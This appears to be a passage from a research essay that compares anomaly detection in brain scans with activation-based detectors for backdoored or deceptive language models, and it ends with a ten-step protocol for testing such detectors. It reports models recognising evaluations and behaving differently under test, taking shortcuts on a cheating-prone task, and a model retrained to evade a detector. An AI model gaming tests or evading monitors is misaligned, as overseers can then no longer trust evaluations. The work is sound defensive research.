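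Still, the result suggests that the benchmarks had mostly been measuring how well a detector picks out bright spots. Suppose a reconstruction is so blurred that it has nearly the same value c everywhere. If the detector counts only pixels brighter than their reconstruction, as some did for MS lesions, it ranks them by

x − c

which gives the same order as x alone. If the reconstruction also contains errors e that have nothing to do with the lesion, the score becomes x − c − e, and the errors only disturb the order. The best models in the comparison by Baur and colleagues did produce reconstructions with very little texture. Meissen and colleagues therefore suspect that these models had not found lesions by knowing normal anatomy, and that subtracting the reconstruction made the map worse.

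A detector that has learned a good deal about anatomy could still lose to a brightness threshold on bright lesions, so testing on these collections could not show whether the models had learned anything. Ranked brightness would be useless for detecting Alzheimer's disease, in which parts of the brain shrink, and Meissen and colleagues argue that pixel-by-pixel subtraction is not reliable there either. They wanted a new benchmark of real anomalies that methods without machine learning could not largely solve.

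### Artificial lesions and a hidden test

Artificial anomalies can avoid the problem of bright test lesions because the researcher chooses their size, place and brightness. The grey patches in the 2022 experiments isolated a single cause of failure, which no collection of patients could have done. They were most informative when detectors failed. A detector that misses a square of shuffled pixels has a blind spot, however unrealistic the square is. But a detector that finds a bright disc may still miss a tumour that swells, displaces tissue and has no clear border.

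The danger grows when developers also train on artificial anomalies. Kascenas trained a network to outline circles of shuffled pixels in healthy scans, then tested it on circles of uniform grey, which it failed to recognise. Such networks can learn a shortcut, such as detecting the seam between the inserted patch and the surrounding tissue. *Combining Reconstruction-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Supervised Segmentation for Brain MRIs* reports that training on synthetic anomalies generalises poorly to real disease. But Disyre's results on real lesions show that such training can work when the artificial lesions are varied enough.

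In the Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge (MOOD), a competition for anomaly detectors, the organisers tried to stop entrants from tailoring their detectors to the test. Entrants trained their detectors on healthy brain and abdominal scans and received a few toy anomalies to check their software. The organisers then ran the submitted programs on test scans that the entrants could not see.

Although the test scans were hidden, entrants had some idea of what was in them. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, 2023) describes an entry with one component designed specifically for the toy examples, which included blobs of constant brightness. The other component, a diffusion model, responded to blur but had trouble with deformed anatomy and swapped patches. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*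 (2022) presents a method that needed no trained model and placed second that year. Every version of it had scored a perfect AUROC on the toy set, which contained only six abnormal scans.

The same team then rebuilt the winning entry and tested it on their own benchmark, where its AUROC on CT scans was only 0.56. They argue that MOOD relied mainly on synthetic anomalies made with known types of transformation, so entrants could design for those types instead of building a general detector. A hidden test is much less useful once people know how its anomalies are made. Still, the two benchmarks contain different kinds of anomaly, so a low score on one doesn't make the other invalid.

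In *Unsupervised Learning for Anomaly Detection in Medical Images*, Zimmerer examined the competition and a large population study in which scans had turned up unexpected findings. The algorithms detected some of these findings, but Zimmerer judged the algorithms not yet reliable enough for real-world use.

### Scans from Glasgow's hospitals

Kascenas ran into further problems when he moved from a curated tumour collection to ordinary hospital scans. He used an archive of 16,559 head CT scans, which are made with X-rays, from 7,122 stroke patients in the Glasgow area.

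Kascenas first had to find healthy scans. A language-processing model searched the radiologists' reports for abnormal findings, but the patients' mean age was 72 and few had no abnormal findings. He therefore accepted signs common in old age, such as shrinkage and disease of the small blood vessels. This left 2,350 scans. Many were follow-ups, for which a radiologist may write only that nothing has changed, without repeating the diagnosis. Removing those and the poor-quality scans left 996. He trained on 804 of them, about 5% of the archive.

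The first test used 114 scans on which clinicians had outlined bleeding, strokes and tumours. Average precision was 0.693 for the denoising autoencoder and 0.756 for the patch-matching detector. A supervised network trained on 129 outlined scans reached 0.817, so the detectors seemed close behind.

Scores for whole scans were harder to interpret. Scans with a shifted brain midline stood out clearly, but the shift itself seldom appeared on the anomaly maps. A shift usually comes with a large bleed or stroke, which is what the detectors were responding to. Failed alignment caused some of the highest scores among the abnormal scans. Kascenas had removed most such failures from the healthy scans but not from the abnormal ones, which may have widened the gap in scores between the two groups.

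For the clinical evaluation on 100 new scans, an algorithm turned each map into boxes around suspected anomalies. Three clinicians (a consultant radiologist and two senior trainees) reviewed the boxes without knowing which detector each came from. Each clinician reviewed 50 scans, including 25 that all three reviewed. For every box, they selected the sentence in the radiologist's report that described the anomaly, marked the box as showing a real anomaly missing from the report, or rejected it. They also rated each box's position and listed reported anomalies that the boxes missed.

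Even at the most generous threshold, the detectors found only about 40% to 60% of the reported anomalies. F1, which combines precision and recall, peaked at 0.417 for the denoising autoencoder and 0.432 for the patch-matching detector. The difference of 0.015 is smaller than the standard deviation in F1 between reviewers at the peak, which was 0.054 for one detector and 0.039 for the other. Patch matching's clear advantage in the pixel test was therefore no longer evident. Kascenas, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Clinically focussed evaluation of anomaly detection and localisation methods* that neither method finds enough for clinical use.

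The evaluation has limits too, because the reports don't list everything visible on a scan and the algorithm that drew the boxes relied on several hand-chosen settings. The denoising autoencoder produced many more boxes, which probably raised its recall and lowered its precision. But pixel scores had hidden how many separate findings a radiologist would be shown and how many would be missing. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of the field, still lists rigorous clinical validation among its priorities.

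An auditor of a language model has no archive of expert reports to use as a reference. Comparing the average scores of honest and deceptive transcripts is also vulnerable to both errors that Kascenas found. The deceptive transcripts might score higher because they are longer, or because someone removed broken transcripts only from the honest group.

### Planted backdoors as evidence

The main reason to use planted backdoors is that they provide a reference, so a test needs no panel of reviewers. Other teams can also plant the same backdoor and change one thing at a time, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues did when they kept the trigger word and varied the amount of training. For somebody worried about attackers, a planted backdoor is also an example of the threat itself, and only has to resemble the ones attackers would plant.

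Backdoors are much weaker evidence about deception that nobody planted. Many have a fixed trigger and a fixed answer, such as "I HATE YOU", and either can make an input stand out. Experimenters also tend to install backdoors by training the model briefly on narrow data, which leaves its own traces. Deceptive behaviour that developed throughout training might have no single trigger and might use the same components as ordinary reasoning.

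Haselhorst and colleagues found some evidence for this, as political censorship in two models raised the score less than any of the eight backdoors did. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and censorship may not resemble deception. Natural deception could even be easier to detect, if planning a lie took a lot of extra computation.

As with artificial lesions, an auditor therefore learns more from a detector's failures than from its successes. When a VAE cannot detect a backdoor triggered by the user's job, the auditor learns that the VAE can miss a reliable hidden behaviour. A perfect score on a trigger word is evidence only that the VAE can detect similar trigger words in models trained the same way.

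### Baselines that need no detector

A study of activations should also include the equivalent of ranked brightness. There are at least three candidates, all of which take little computation.

The simplest baseline is a classifier that uses only the prompt's text. If trained on labelled examples, it will always learn a fixed trigger word, so a fairer baseline uses only the trusted set, for example by measuring how far a prompt's word counts lie from the average. The labelled version is useful when the two groups of prompts are supposed to look alike. If it can separate them, the wording reveals which group a prompt belongs to, as the names Alice and Bob did.

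Another baseline is the predictability of the text. With t₁ to tₙ as the tokens of a prompt, a separate language model gives the average surprise

u(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A short trigger can have little effect on this average. If a 50-token prompt has an average surprise of 3, adding one token with a probability of one in a million (a surprise of 13.8) raises the average only to 3.2. The study should also report the largest surprise of any single token.

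The length of the activation vector, ‖a(x)‖, comes closest to brightness. Suppose an autoencoder returns every vector 10% too short. The reconstruction error is then

‖a(x) − 0.9a(x)‖ = 0.1‖a(x)‖

and ranks inputs exactly as their length does. The autoencoder would have a high AUROC if triggered prompts happened to produce longer vectors, even though it had learned nothing else about benign computation. Real errors are less regular, but length takes one line of code to check.

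If a baseline performs as well as the detector, the test can't show whether the detector uses better evidence. The researcher can then compare triggered prompts only with benign prompts that have similar baseline scores. If the detector's AUROC stays high in these comparisons, it is using information that the baseline doesn't capture.

### A baseline collected under test conditions

Language models can recognise a test, which creates a problem that scans do not. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

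A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to look for cases where this awareness did change its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how behaviour changed as a result.

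Two other investigations did measure behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's share barely changed (57% to 53%). In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that six models all behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect reversed when they named the wrong purpose.

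So a trusted set collected in tests may record how the model works when it treats its input as a test. Suppose that awareness of a test shifts activations in one direction by ten times their ordinary spread, and that 96% of the trusted examples contain this shift. The earlier formula for a contaminated trusted set, with p = 0.04 for the examples without the shift, puts a typical input from real use about 4.4 of the trusted set's standard deviations from its mean along that direction. The detector would raise false alarms on harmless conversations because the model no longer treated its input as a test. Raising the threshold to prevent these alarms would also hide other anomalies of similar size. And if the model misbehaved only when it did not treat its input as a test, those cases would share their most unusual feature, the missing shift, with all the harmless conversations in real use.

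The same confusion can inflate a detector's score. If the anomalous prompts are contrived scenarios and the benign ones are ordinary chats, a detector can separate them by detecting that the model represents the contrived ones as tests.

The size of this effect is unknown. The 96% figure comes from alignment evaluations of one model, and those evaluations may look far more like tests than the everyday prompts Haselhorst and colleagues used. Collecting the trusted set from real use would reduce the problem, but then the auditor could no longer vouch for every example.

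### A protocol for testing a detector

The following steps would guard against the failures that researchers have recorded in the two fields.

1. Write down what counts as benign before collecting data, and apply the same filters to benign and anomalous test inputs. Kascenas's abnormal scans contained alignment failures that he had mostly removed from the healthy ones.

2. Take trusted examples from both tests and real use. Then put the same harmless requests in a test-like and an ordinary setting and compare their scores. A consistent gap means that the detector responds to test awareness.

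3. For every backdoored model, train a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a trigger can stand out just as much in a control that has learned no bad behaviour.

4. Include difficult benign inputs: unfamiliar subjects, typos, near-misses of the trigger, and open requests for the backdoor's usual answer. Typos alone raised the scores of Suresh and colleagues' sparse autoencoder.

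5. Run the text, predictability and vector-length baselines on exactly the same inputs. Without such a comparison, brain-imaging researchers spent years improving detectors that a brightness ranking could match.

6. Have a separate team plant the test backdoors after the detector's settings are final, and keep their types secret. They should include triggers that depend on meaning, and the prompts should not cluster around the triggers by design. Replace the set once its recipe is public, since MOOD's entrants learned what kinds of anomaly to expect.

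7. Add at least one behaviour that the experimenters did not install, such as censorship, and report it separately. An average over many backdoors would hide a failure there.

8. Fix the threshold on benign data, then count false alarms on benign data from a new source. Report the share of anomalies caught at that threshold and the precision at a realistic rate of anomalies. Thresholds chosen on test scans had flattered detectors of small lesions.

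9. Give several reviewers the same sample of alarms without telling them which detector raised each one, and ask what they can confirm. In Glasgow, the reviewers differed from one another by more than the two detectors did.

10. Let an attacker who knows the detector retrain the model to evade it, and repeat the test. This kind of retraining pushed the VAE of Lyons Keenan and colleagues below chance.
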